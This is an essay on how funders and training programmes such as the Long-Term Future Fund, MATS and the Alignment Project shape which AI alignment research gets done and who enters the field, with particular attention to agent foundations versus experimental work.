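OpenAI has published the most favorable description of speculative research. It announced a $7.5 million gift to the Alignment Project in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* and argued that the field needs conceptual and "blue-sky" ideas. It particularly wanted support for research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working as AI advanced. This description would suit someone who thinks the field has misunderstood what a goal is.

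However, she can't apply for any of it. The gift paid for more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted, perhaps 12 at the average grant size. It did not create a new programme or change how the Alignment Project chose its grants. The reviewers used AISI's criteria, including tangible outputs and a track record.

OpenAI had a good reason to let others choose the projects, since a company that chose them itself might steer outside research towards its own interests. The $7.5 million gift is small for OpenAI, but it is still evidence that the company wants more alignment research done elsewhere. It is almost no evidence of whether anyone will fund a newcomer with an undeveloped idea.

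### The Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 report

For a few months in 2019, applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund could learn far more about why it made its grants. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grantees, who received $875,150 in total. For many of them, a fund manager explained at length why he had recommended the grant and what worried him about it.

| Recipient | Main reason for the grant | Doubt or conflict the manager disclosed |
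|---|---|---|
| Anand Srinivasan, $30,000 | A promising attempt to prove what particular AI systems can't represent | He and the manager had founded a company together |
| Alex Turner, $30,000 | He studied in public, sought criticism early and soon had ideas of his own | The manager doubted that his line of research would help with the core problems |
| Connor Flexman, $20,000 | Potential as a generalist researcher, and a strong recommendation from a collaborator | They lived in the same house, and the manager had seen no externally verifiable evidence of his competence |
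| Orpheus Lummis, $10,000 | Time to study before a PhD | The manager felt less confident about this grant than about any other he recommended |

Srinivasan received one of three $30,000 grants for "deconfusion", which means clarifying the basic concepts of a subject. Another recipient looked to theoretical biology for better concepts of safety. Alex Zhu, who recommended all three grants, thought the recipients' research directions were promising and said he learned a lot about AI safety every time he talked to each of them. Researchers at MIRI would assess the quality of the work. A reader with a research question about goals could see that this fund had paid for similar research mainly because of conversations with the researchers, and that she would need to talk to a grant-maker too.

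Turner had conventional credentials as a doctoral student, but the reasons for his grant were unusual. Oliver Habryka, the manager who recommended it, valued the way Turner worked and asked readers not to take the grant as an endorsement of Turner's research direction. On the direction, Habryka relied on other researchers who were excited about it. His public recommendation to fund research he doubted is good evidence that applicants don't have to share his opinions.

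Habryka said he could have made more publicly defensible arguments for some of his choices, but he tried to give his real reasons, even though they were harder to explain. The version on the Effective Altruism Forum, Long-Term Future Fund (2019), drew more than 180 comments. One reader found it more informative than a typical report from the charity evaluator GiveWell and said it had shown what kind of project one could pitch to the fund. This is direct evidence that publishing reasons can show people what a fund might support, though it comes from one person who wasn't planning to apply.

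Other readers were much less happy, especially about a recommended $28,000 grant to give mathematics competitors copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan-fiction novel that teaches scientific reasoning. One critic thought the case for the grant lacked evidence and careful analysis, and that a newcomer who saw it would be "utterly disenchanted" with effective altruism. A private donor paid for the books before the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that ran the fund, decided whether to pay for them.

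Another reader thought that a funder should make a grant like this privately or not at all. Private grants protect a funder's reputation, and some projects need confidentiality. But the next person with an odd project learns nothing from a private grant, so a funder that hides its boldest choices will look more cautious than it is.

The most serious objection was that the fund relied on personal networks. One reader wanted a fund where living near a grant-maker, or otherwise knowing one, was not a key factor in getting money. Habryka replied that he had never interacted directly with about 6 of the 14 recipients he wrote about. He also relied on recommendations from people he trusted and on applicants' public writing. Asked why the fund rejected applications, he first said that some plans seemed good but he had no time to assess the people behind them. Assessing a stranger properly would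 take at least 5 more hours, and often 10.

Newcomers could learn from the report that the fund didn't mind unusual ideas but had trouble with applicants it didn't know. This was useful information that a more polished report would probably have left out. It also suggested that newcomers could write about their ideas in public before applying.

The discussion also included a public refusal. An academic with published papers had asked for money to study how to feed people after a disaster that disabled electricity, and he publicly requested feedback. Habryka answered that the organisation behind the proposal did decent work but that he didn't find its central case compelling. He also mentioned bad experiences with some of its team and the disadvantages of being based in Alaska. Newcomers reading this could see that an academic post and several papers didn't guarantee a grant.

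This case is an imperfect example because the proposal was fairly original. It also shows why visible refusals are rare, since the organisation then had to defend its staff in public. A funder can get part of the benefit of a visible refusal by describing rejected applications without naming anyone, as the Long-Term Future Fund later did.

### From long explanations to short ones

One commenter warned that defending 14 detailed write-ups against sometimes rude criticism would discourage such reports in future. The write-ups did get shorter, with explanations of varying length in August 2019 and only brief reasons by November. Habryka, in *Long-Term Future Fund*, blamed a lack of time caused by restructuring, fundraising and other commitments, and planned to add more detail a few weeks later. He had said he was quite happy with how people received the April report. The criticism may have contributed,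 but workload seems the more likely cause.

Spending even one hour writing about each of the 263 grants made in the year to March 2023 would have taken more than six working weeks. Even long write-ups can be unclear. Sempere reviewed the early rounds for *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* and still found the reasoning for some grants opaque. He also thought managers sometimes had information they chose not to publish.

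A fund could credibly show what it is willing to support by writing in detail about just the five grants that would most surprise an outsider, including at least one to somebody the managers had never met. These five would give applicants a misleading picture of the average grant, so the fund would also need to publish totals for all its grants.

### The fund's closure and its successor

The Long-Term Future Fund is now closing. Since 2017 it has made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, its former chair called it the only "anything, anytime" grant-maker, which made it valuable to people whose ideas didn't fit any funder's list of topics.

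*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives the departing lead's reasons. He and the other managers had other work that seemed more valuable, and he shared Habryka's doubts about full-time grant-making. He wrote that many of the grants he was most excited about had created the most legal risk for CEA. Grants to individuals were among the legally complex ones, and some unusual grants also put CEA's reputation at risk. Over time, he found himself shaping what he was "willing to consider" to suit CEA's operations.

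This is an unusually candid account of how a fund can become more cautious without announcing it. The manager stopped considering certain projects, with no need to change the fund's published scope. Applicants who judged the fund by that scope or by its 2019 grants could have overestimated their chances. He thought CEA had made a reasonable tradeoff, and CEA is now trying to reduce the friction.

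The departing lead didn't want to hand over the fund's name, because he thought its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Applicants have the same reason to be careful about relying on published grants. A grant shows what somebody was willing to fund, and is a much weaker signal once that person leaves.

About three-quarters of the remaining money, or $2.8 million, will go to existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons. This new platform from Habryka uses the S-process, accepts applications at any time and can fund individuals. Its first round is expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The old managers will still decide where the $2.8 million goes, so those grants should still reflect some of their willingness to take risks.

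The other quarter, about $0.9 million, will help start the Transformative AI Fund, run by a new full-time team. EA Funds describes the fund as early-stage, fast and tolerant of failure. It takes applications from individuals at any time, and its grants will typically be below $150,000. The team expects many of its best grants to be for things it wouldn't have known to ask for.

At $60,000 a year each, $0.9 million would pay 15 researchers for one year, so the fund needs more donors before it can support many people for longer. It mainly argues to donors that AI safety lacks organisations that can absorb the large amount of money about to arrive. Reading this, people who want to found such an organisation will more easily see themselves as candidates for funding than people who want two quiet years to think.

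The fund seems to understand that its launch announcement proves little. It asks people to judge it instead by the reports it plans to publish every quarter, with figures, examples of grants and the reasons for them. The first is due before the end of 2026. An applicant who can wait might check the reports for a grant to someone with no track record and no finished plan.

### Whether large funders have left agent foundations

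Kidd believed that large funders had drifted away from agent foundations and interpretability. This looks out of date about interpretability, because one of Coefficient Giving's starred areas includes methods for searching a model's internal activity for the causes of bad behaviour.

The part about agent foundations is harder to test, partly because "drifted away" could mean a smaller share of the funding or a smaller amount. In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed an average of $1.25 million a year to MIRI. That would be about 0.8% of the more than $150 million that Coefficient Giving's technical team granted in 2025. Agent foundations could therefore almost disappear from the funder's public image even if its funding stayed the same.

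The share was larger in some places in the past. In the April 2019 round, the three deconfusion grants, together with Turner's grant and $50,000 for MIRI, came to $170,000, or 19% of the total. This count is generous because Turner's thesis was only partly about agent foundations and MIRI could spend its money on anything. The figure also comes from a single round of a small fund, so it can't represent the large funders.

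Some funders are still interested in theory. In describing the Alignment Project, OpenAI mentions computational complexity, game theory and information theory, none of which requires experiments on today's models. But much of this is conventional academic mathematics applied to a new problem, and it may not include the basic conceptual questions that people in agent foundations care about most.

Grants could also fall because of researchers' own decisions. MIRI shifted its main effort to policy and public communication in 2024, so any drop in money for its technical work would partly reflect that choice. Others who might take up such work may not apply for grants if they believe nobody wants it.

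On this evidence, agent foundations has probably become a much smaller share of what large funders pay for, but it is unclear whether the amount of money has fallen. To settle this, experts would have to sort every technical safety grant the main funders have made since 2016 by topic, without seeing the dates. They would also need to know how many proposals each funder received, because a funder that rejects good proposals in agent foundations has a different problem from one that never gets any.

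### Why funders are cautious

Some of this caution is justified. A strange grant can embarrass people who had no part in the decision, as the 2019 critics feared, and a funder that loses its reputation may no longer be able to help anyone. CEA ran many other projects, so it had more to lose from one foolish-looking grant than a donor spending her own money. It may therefore be better for a separate organisation to make the riskiest grants.

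Funders that spend other people's money also owe those people an explanation. One of the critics in 2019 complained that EA Funds couldn't both make risky grants and be the usual recommendation for newcomers who wanted to give effectively. The Transformative AI Fund answers this well by telling donors that most grants will achieve little or nothing, and that anyone who dislikes this may have a good reason not to donate. Applicants should find that more convincing than a promise to them, because the fund could lose donations by saying it. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, EA Funds has also agreed to an outside evaluation, planned for early 2027. The evaluators could make the fund more cautious if they counted every failed grant against it.

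Funders also worry that an open invitation will bring in many weak applications. The Alignment Project drew 800 applications, though AISI was offering up to £1 million. The EA Hotel, a smaller case from the 2019 discussion, offered people free accommodation in Blackpool, an English seaside town, while they worked on effective altruist projects. Its founder was surprised by how few people from outside the movement applied, even though The Economist and The Times wrote about it. But applicants had to move to Blackpool, and a cash grant that people could spend anywhere might have attracted more opportunists.

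The strongest reason for caution may be the harm to applicants. At least 740 applications to the Alignment Project failed, and if each took 20 hours, people spent more than seven working years on them. A funder that advertises its openness without changing how it selects people will add to this waste. It will also teach newcomers that such invitations mean nothing, making it harder for the next sincere funder to attract applicants.

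A funder can reduce this harm by making the first stage short and publishing success rates for different kinds of applicant. Suppose it reported that 200 people without a degree or institutional affiliation had applied and 5 had received grants. Many readers would decide not to apply. But someone with an unusual question could look up what those 5 had proposed and get a much better idea of whether to apply.

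## How funding shapes which young people enter the field

Most people decide what to learn long before they read a call for proposals. Suppose a 20-year-old mathematics student hears about AI risk and wonders what it means for a system to have a goal. The jobs she sees advertised are for machine-learning engineers, so she takes a machine-learning course and applies to a ten-week training programme. She runs an experiment there because ten weeks is long enough for one, and the experiment gets her a job. Five years later she is mentoring newcomers and advising funders on applications, but she has never found a good time to work on her question about goals, even though nobody rejected it.

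Other people with the same interest leave along the way.

| Step | What favours experiments on existing models | Who tends to leave or change direction |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing which work pays | More vacancies, with a clearer way into them | People who want to do theory and need a salary |
| Choosing what to learn | Ready-made courses and coding tests | People whose question has no syllabus |
| Joining a programme | More mentors who need help with experiments | People with their own question and no mentor for it |
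| Producing something | Results within months, which help with the next application | People whose ideas are still vague after ten weeks |
| Mentoring and assessing others | Assessors who came up the same way | Newcomers whose questions no assessor finds promising |

Small differences at each step can add up. Suppose 30 of 100 newcomers want to work on foundations, and 60% of them get through each of four steps, compared with 80% of everyone else. About 33 people remain at the end, and only about 4 of them want to work on foundations, so that group's share falls from 30% to 12%. No single gatekeeper would notice much bias. But the numbers would look the same if some of those who dropped out had changed their minds for good reasons.

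All of these steps can take place inside the field's own institutions, where, according to Transformer, young researchers can get training, find funding and publish their work. As a result, few outsiders are in a position to notice what the steps leave out.

In a discussion of Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), a MATS mentor wrote that participants' careers benefit most from legible projects, even when mentors want them to spend their time thinking. The mentor had spent a three-month internship in 2017 sitting around and thinking about AI safety, had produced a few blog posts, and believed the experience had probably encouraged deeper thinking later. For a recent cohort, the mentor had picked people who seemed happy to do the same. Another commenter, who was new to AI and had no PhD or coding skills, wrote that it had been "incredibly difficult" to find mentors with room for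 "just thinking" about intelligence, and had felt unsure about applying at all.

Kidd agreed that strong Connectors, people who link new theory with experiments, seemed to make up a smaller share of MATS participants than before. He thought their number had generally risen as the program grew, and he attributed the smaller share to mentors moving from theory to experiments. Someone else suspected that participants skipped strategy discussions because they were competing for money to extend their stay. Kidd replied that 75% of the latest cohort had received an extension, so the pressure might not be that great.

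### Wentworth's postmortem

John Wentworth, the researcher funded to work on natural abstractions, gave a much bleaker account in a December 2024 LessWrong post, *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem*. He wrote that he had hoped alignment would stop being pre-paradigmatic and start making faster progress. He had given up that hope because he thought streetlighting had come to dominate the field, leaving few people working on the problems that might decide whether humanity survives. He started from this view and did not try to convince people who disagreed.

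Wentworth explained it partly by selection. Newcomers who attack the hardest problems usually get nowhere. Some of them leave. Others switch to a more manageable problem, find a reason to believe it matters, and soon have results. They get the jobs and grants, and the next newcomers learn from them. Wentworth also thought that people flinch away from problems so difficult that they can't see where to start. None of this requires bad faith, since it is enough for funders to prefer people who seem to be making progress.

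His remedy was to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a postdoctoral physicist, because he thought most newcomers lacked the skills to make any progress on the hard problems. He also discussed whether to keep these recruits apart from the existing field so that they wouldn't pick up its habits.

This would mean funding unconventional approaches by people with fairly conventional credentials. Wentworth used the physicist as a measure of skill, but a funder that asked for a physics background on its application form would again be screening by degree. Skill also would not solve the whole problem, because a physicist who needs a second grant has the same reason as anyone else to choose a project that produces something within a year.

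Commenters on a MATS report had already argued over the main replies seven months earlier. One expected the most useful research to start with somebody trying something very simple, getting a surprising result and following it up. If so, choosing problems by how important they look in advance won't work very well. The commenter compared a theorist who claims to know the hard part of alignment to someone planning a climb before reaching base camp. Easy research can also prove useful later. Work on breaking a model's internal activity into understandable parts let researchers create "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

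The opponent replied that planning to reach the important problems later is exactly what streetlighting looks like. The opponent argued that people can rule out some research directions without knowing the solution, because if any solution must deal with a certain difficulty, research that never touches that difficulty won't lead to one. The opponent also denied that today's language models are minds in the relevant sense, and so doubted that studying them would reveal much about the systems that might be dangerous.

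The main disagreement is over how much today's models resemble those future systems, which nobody can measure yet. I find the replies convincing against the claim that experimental work is useless, but much less convincing against the claim that there is too much of it. The drift towards experiments in Wentworth's selection story also doesn't show by itself that the field is making a mistake. If experiments were the better way to make progress, people who came to understand the field would also move towards them, get results and train others.

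### What employers told MATS

That argument appears in MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. The report is based on 31 interviews with senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders, policy experts and others, held in the winter and spring of 2024 and lasting between half an hour and two hours each. The interviewees were anonymous, and MATS published its own summary of the consensus, so readers can't tell how many people held each view.

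MATS described Connectors, the more experimental Iterators, and Amplifiers, who know enough to do research but are best at managing and communicating. It ranked these types by how much each kind of employer or funder wanted them.

| Where the work is | First preference | Second preference |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Safety organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
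| Safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Connectors appear only in the last row. A small organisation built around one Connector's idea has less need for a second idea than for people to test the first. One interviewee complained that there were already plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good.

According to MATS, funders of independent research said there were plenty of talented applicants, but they wanted more proposals in a few existing directions and not "a profusion of speculative new agendas". This is unusually direct evidence that some funders preferred familiar work. But MATS also noticed that many aspiring Connectors were applying to training programmes, apparently more than anyone wanted to hire. If funders' preferences were putting off nearly everyone with ideas of their own, there should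 have been a shortage of such people. Those who stayed away may have been better than those who applied, but we can't assess people who never applied.

In comments on *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, MATS said it had deliberately written little about the people needed to found new organisations. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team said its most important vacancy was for managers, so even among large companies, Iterators were not always the top hiring need.

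The fiercest argument about the MATS report was over the word "needs" in its original title, *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*. A critic took it to mean what humanity needs to solve alignment, but MATS meant the people organisations wanted to hire. MATS sensibly changed the title, since a student could easily have mistaken a description of the job market for advice about what matters.

The critic's larger objection was that experts' hiring preferences may be poor guidance for newcomers, because the experts may not know how to turn effort into progress. The critic had the impression that a couple of years earlier, nearly all of them would have admitted that their own alignment plans wouldn't work. A field in that position may need newcomers to try something else. Another critic feared that training people for existing vacancies would reinforce the field's mistakes, and doubted that anyone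 worked full-time on deciding which positions should exist.

MATS replied that it was describing the market and that misleading newcomers about it would help nobody. It added a note that there were few opportunities in theoretical work unconnected to current AI methods, and invited anyone who disliked this to found organisations, support newcomers or petition funders. I think MATS was right to be honest, but such warnings also steer students towards machine-learning courses, which can help keep the market as it is.

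The first critic suggested how funders might become part of this loop. Funders rely on people they trust, and that trust develops from thousands of small remarks about what is and isn't important. Before examining a proposal, a funder already has an unspoken sense of what deserves attention. Three years' support for a young person without a plan doesn't seem important, so few young people prepare to ask for it. A funder that looks for such people then finds hardly any and correctly concludes that few are waiting to apply. The critic presented these as assumptions that might be false, and nobody seems to have tested them.

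### What has changed since 2024

MATS repeated the exercise with 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025. Employers still preferred Iterators, but a majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over routine experiments. Kidd discussed the same shift in a January 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Coding agents were reducing the engineering skill that research required, so skill at running experiments was becoming less of an advantage.

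If employers are right about this, students who followed their 2024 advice may reach the job market just as it changes, which would give funders a reason to look past current vacancies. But employers may be wrong. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, the update's author said that MATS had not formally checked.

The new interviews also showed that employers, who lacked enough senior people to supervise beginners, preferred candidates who had worked directly with someone they trusted. They found this more informative than credentials, job interviews or even publications. This preference might help a newcomer without a degree, but she would first have to get into a programme where such a person could observe her. By early 2026, many AI safety research fellowships were accepting fewer than 3% of applicants.

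People close to MATS disagree about how tougher selection has affected the quality of its participants. Kidd reported that MATS accepted 33% of first-stage applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3% in summer 2025, while mentors' ratings and coding scores rose. A critic who hires for Lightcone, apparently Oliver Habryka, thought it very obvious that the typical participant had become a worse contributor to the field, and claimed that half of them couldn't explain why AI might threaten human existence. Kidd rejected that figure. Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth rounds thought quality had slipped slightly, although the fourth had also included more very incompetent people. The two sides may partly be measuring different things. Kidd's figures suggest that participants are better at machine learning, and he said they now spent more time on experiments and less on strategy, which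 he thought was good.

Another critic accused MATS of having "kicked out" nearly all the mentors who worked on real problems. Kidd explained that the remark referred to two people, that MATS had relied on a committee including experts in their field, and that he had offered both of them help with hiring. The critic admitted the accusation was low-effort and called MATS the most impressively run organisation they had encountered, but still didn't accept deference to a committee as an excuse. Such deference is the last step in the table. A committee that reflects the field's current opinions will choose mentors who share them, and those mentors will choose the newcomers.

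In 2026, Dan Braun wrote in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that job and funding incentives were biased against ambitious safety research, and he thanked people who had pursued such work even though it hadn't worked out. His examples included some interpretability, theories of deep learning and agent foundations. One commenter agreed about jobs, many of which are at AI companies with immediate problems to solve, but not about funding. The commenter also wasn't excited about encouraging more agent foundations and thought LessWrong's users were too credulous about ambitious new ideas.

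A grant-maker at Coefficient Giving could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the past year to people who knew the LessWrong literature well, wanted to reduce the risk from misaligned AI, and were using mathematics to try to make AI safe with more certainty. That is about a quarter of the $150 million that its technical team granted in 2025, if the periods are comparable. Much of this mathematics may not be agent foundations, but the figure makes it hard to claim that large funders won't pay for ambitious theory.

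But a student deciding what to learn a year earlier couldn't have known about these grants. Many were only a few months old, and the funder had not yet announced all of them. The funder's criteria also describe people who already know the field. Braun's argument was about pay, and he never claimed that ambitious researchers couldn't get funding. He guessed that Steven Byrnes, an independent researcher who studies brain-like AI, could earn at least ten times as much doing less ambitious work at an AI company.

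### How far money moves researchers

The most relevant measurement comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers compared the topics on which NIH offered to fund research with scientists' earlier work, and estimated how much extra funding it took to attract people from further away. Moving a scientist even slightly from her usual subject took a lot of money.

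If alignment researchers are similar, a modest grant will persuade few people who have spent five years running experiments on language models to switch to agent foundations. Newcomers have much less to give up, so the same money should affect them more. Funding newcomers would then be the cheapest way to change what the field works on. However, I am inferring this from a study of established scientists, and students may care more about the career that follows a grant than about the grant itself.

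Surveys can show what researchers think without showing what would lead them to change what they work on. In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed more than 100 alignment researchers. Few thought that current work was on track to solve alignment before human-level AI arrived, and they tended to think that the field was missing plausible approaches. Incentives might explain why people who believe this don't switch to a neglected approach, but each may instead reasonably think that somebody else is better suited to it, or may not know which one to choose.

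More recent evidence suggests that people do respond to a general invitation. In 2026, interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety, and to 7 people who lead organisations or recruit for them. The professionals had taken seriously the field's public calls for more people. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. But the interviewers found most of the professionals through an earlier article on the same subject, and some interviewees mentioned job losses in government and technology and growing public concern about AI, so the effect of the invitation alone is unclear.

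The professionals had more trouble finding out what kind of application would succeed. Nine of them didn't know which signals mattered. One had heard that building something would show initiative, but nobody could say what to build. Five people on the hiring side described questions that were supposed to be about values but tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended. These interviews concerned jobs more than research grants, and the professionals were well into their careers. A 20-year-old with an odd idea would probably find it at least as hard to tell which signals matter.

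No study seems to have isolated how a funder's signal affects what newcomers choose to do. A training programme could measure this cheaply by telling a random half of the people who register for information that a named funder will support two years of theory with no required papers, then comparing what the two halves propose. The offer would have to be real. The comparison would show whether belief about funding is the bottleneck, as the commenter in 2021 suspected, but not whether any extra theory was good.

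### Other explanations

Employers may matter more than grant-makers in shaping who enters the field. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024) argues along these lines, claiming that many training programmes prepare people for well-paid, prestigious jobs as a flawed substitute for reducing the risk from AI. If AI companies' salaries attract the students, a foundation offering $60,000 can't do much about it. But Kidd reports that 22% of MATS alumni work on safety at for-profit companies, and estimates that about 2% work on making AI more capable at the leading ones. Most alumni therefore don't end up on a company salary, though the hope of one may still affect what they learn. A reply to *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* pointed out that laboratories often choose research directions for accidental reasons, such as what appeals to their leaders and who happens to be free.

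A shortage of mentors would produce much the same pattern. In 2024, MATS thought agent foundations was particularly short of good mentors and invited experienced researchers to get in touch. If a lack of mentors is the cause, more stipends would mostly pay people to work alone. But the shortage may itself result from earlier funding, since people who couldn't get support for theory ten years ago are not available to teach it now.

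Scepticism among senior AI scientists, which someone in the 2021 exchange blamed for holding young people back, fits the evidence less well. It could explain why few students worked on AI safety, but not why those who now do prefer experiments. Prominent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio have also since taken up the subject.

People may also have concluded that experimental work is more useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team largely gave up trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now chooses problems that it thinks directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, and measures its progress on test tasks. Neel Nanda, who works there and helped found the subject, thinks its most ambitious version is probably dead. These researchers had salaries and had pursued the ambitious goal for years, so a lack of grants for newcomers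 can't explain their decision. Nora Ammann also came to want more contact with experiments after watching theoretical projects at PIBBSS come to nothing.

Critics reply that the new way of measuring progress will change what people study. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability has to compete on test tasks with simpler methods that never look inside the model, so the research that survives is whatever beats those methods, even if it explains nothing. The argument is plausible, but it concerns the effects of the change and doesn't show that the team had bad reasons for making it.

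I suspect sincere judgement explains a good deal of the shift, probably more than Wentworth allows. It is hard to separate from the other causes, because people form their judgement at work, among colleagues chosen by the same employers and funders.

What a funder should do depends on which explanation is right. If newcomers avoid theory because they expect no money, a credible offer of funding would help. If there is nobody to teach them, the funder should first pay experienced theorists to mentor them. And if most people who understand the field have good reasons to prefer experiments, the funder needs an argument for disagreeing with them before it spends anything.

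The shortage of people who can evaluate ambitious proposals could be easier to fix than people assume. Someone in the 2026 discussion guessed that only a few dozen people could do this seriously, and that they were busy and had strong opinions. But Braun wrote that funders asked leading interpretability researchers about far fewer proposals than they could handle, and he expected the same in other areas.

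### What it costs to try

People who enter the field take a risk that funders can easily overlook. Richard, the funded researcher in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* who had left by 2021, faced barriers besides money. As a beginner, he found it hard to know what to study or how, and thought that working through a mathematics textbook might not be the best way to learn what he needed. He also disliked a common question on application forms about what the applicant would do without the grant. Funders ask it to direct money where it will make a difference, but the most resourceful people have a good second plan, so an honest answer may count against them.

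Adam Shimi said that if research doesn't work out, having stopped work for a year can damage the career a person hoped to return to. Shimi added that people in France are harder to dismiss and so less used to risk. A researcher living on a grant there could also have trouble renting a flat without an employment contract, sorting out taxes and saving in case of unemployment. Another interviewee thought grants were risky and small compared with Silicon Valley pay, and was trying to earn enough to do independent work without them. Someone else had found the attempt demoralising because they received almost no feedback.

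A researcher can lose more by accepting a grant than the funder spends on it. Suppose a software engineer who earns $150,000 accepts a one-year grant of $60,000, giving up $90,000. There is an 80% chance that nobody renews the grant, and she would then need six months to find another job, losing a further $75,000. Her expected loss is $150,000, two and a half times what the funder spends. She also can't spread her risk over 100 grants, as the funder can.

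A 21-year-old without a salary gives up much less to take a short grant than someone with a paid job, which is one reason these grants attract young people. But she may also have no savings to live on while she looks for other work after the grant ends. The people who can most easily afford to try are therefore those with little to give up and a family who can support them. A funder that offers only short grants favors these people, whatever credentials it requires.

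A hits-based funder can do well even if most of its grants are bad bets for the people who accept them. One LessWrong post made the same point about investors and the founders they encourage. Accepting may still be sensible for an applicant who knows the odds. At least three of the professionals interviewed in 2026 had left stable, well-paid jobs to try to enter AI safety while supporting families. Anyone considering doing the same for a one-year grant should be able to find out how many earlier recipients got a second grant and what the others are doing now.
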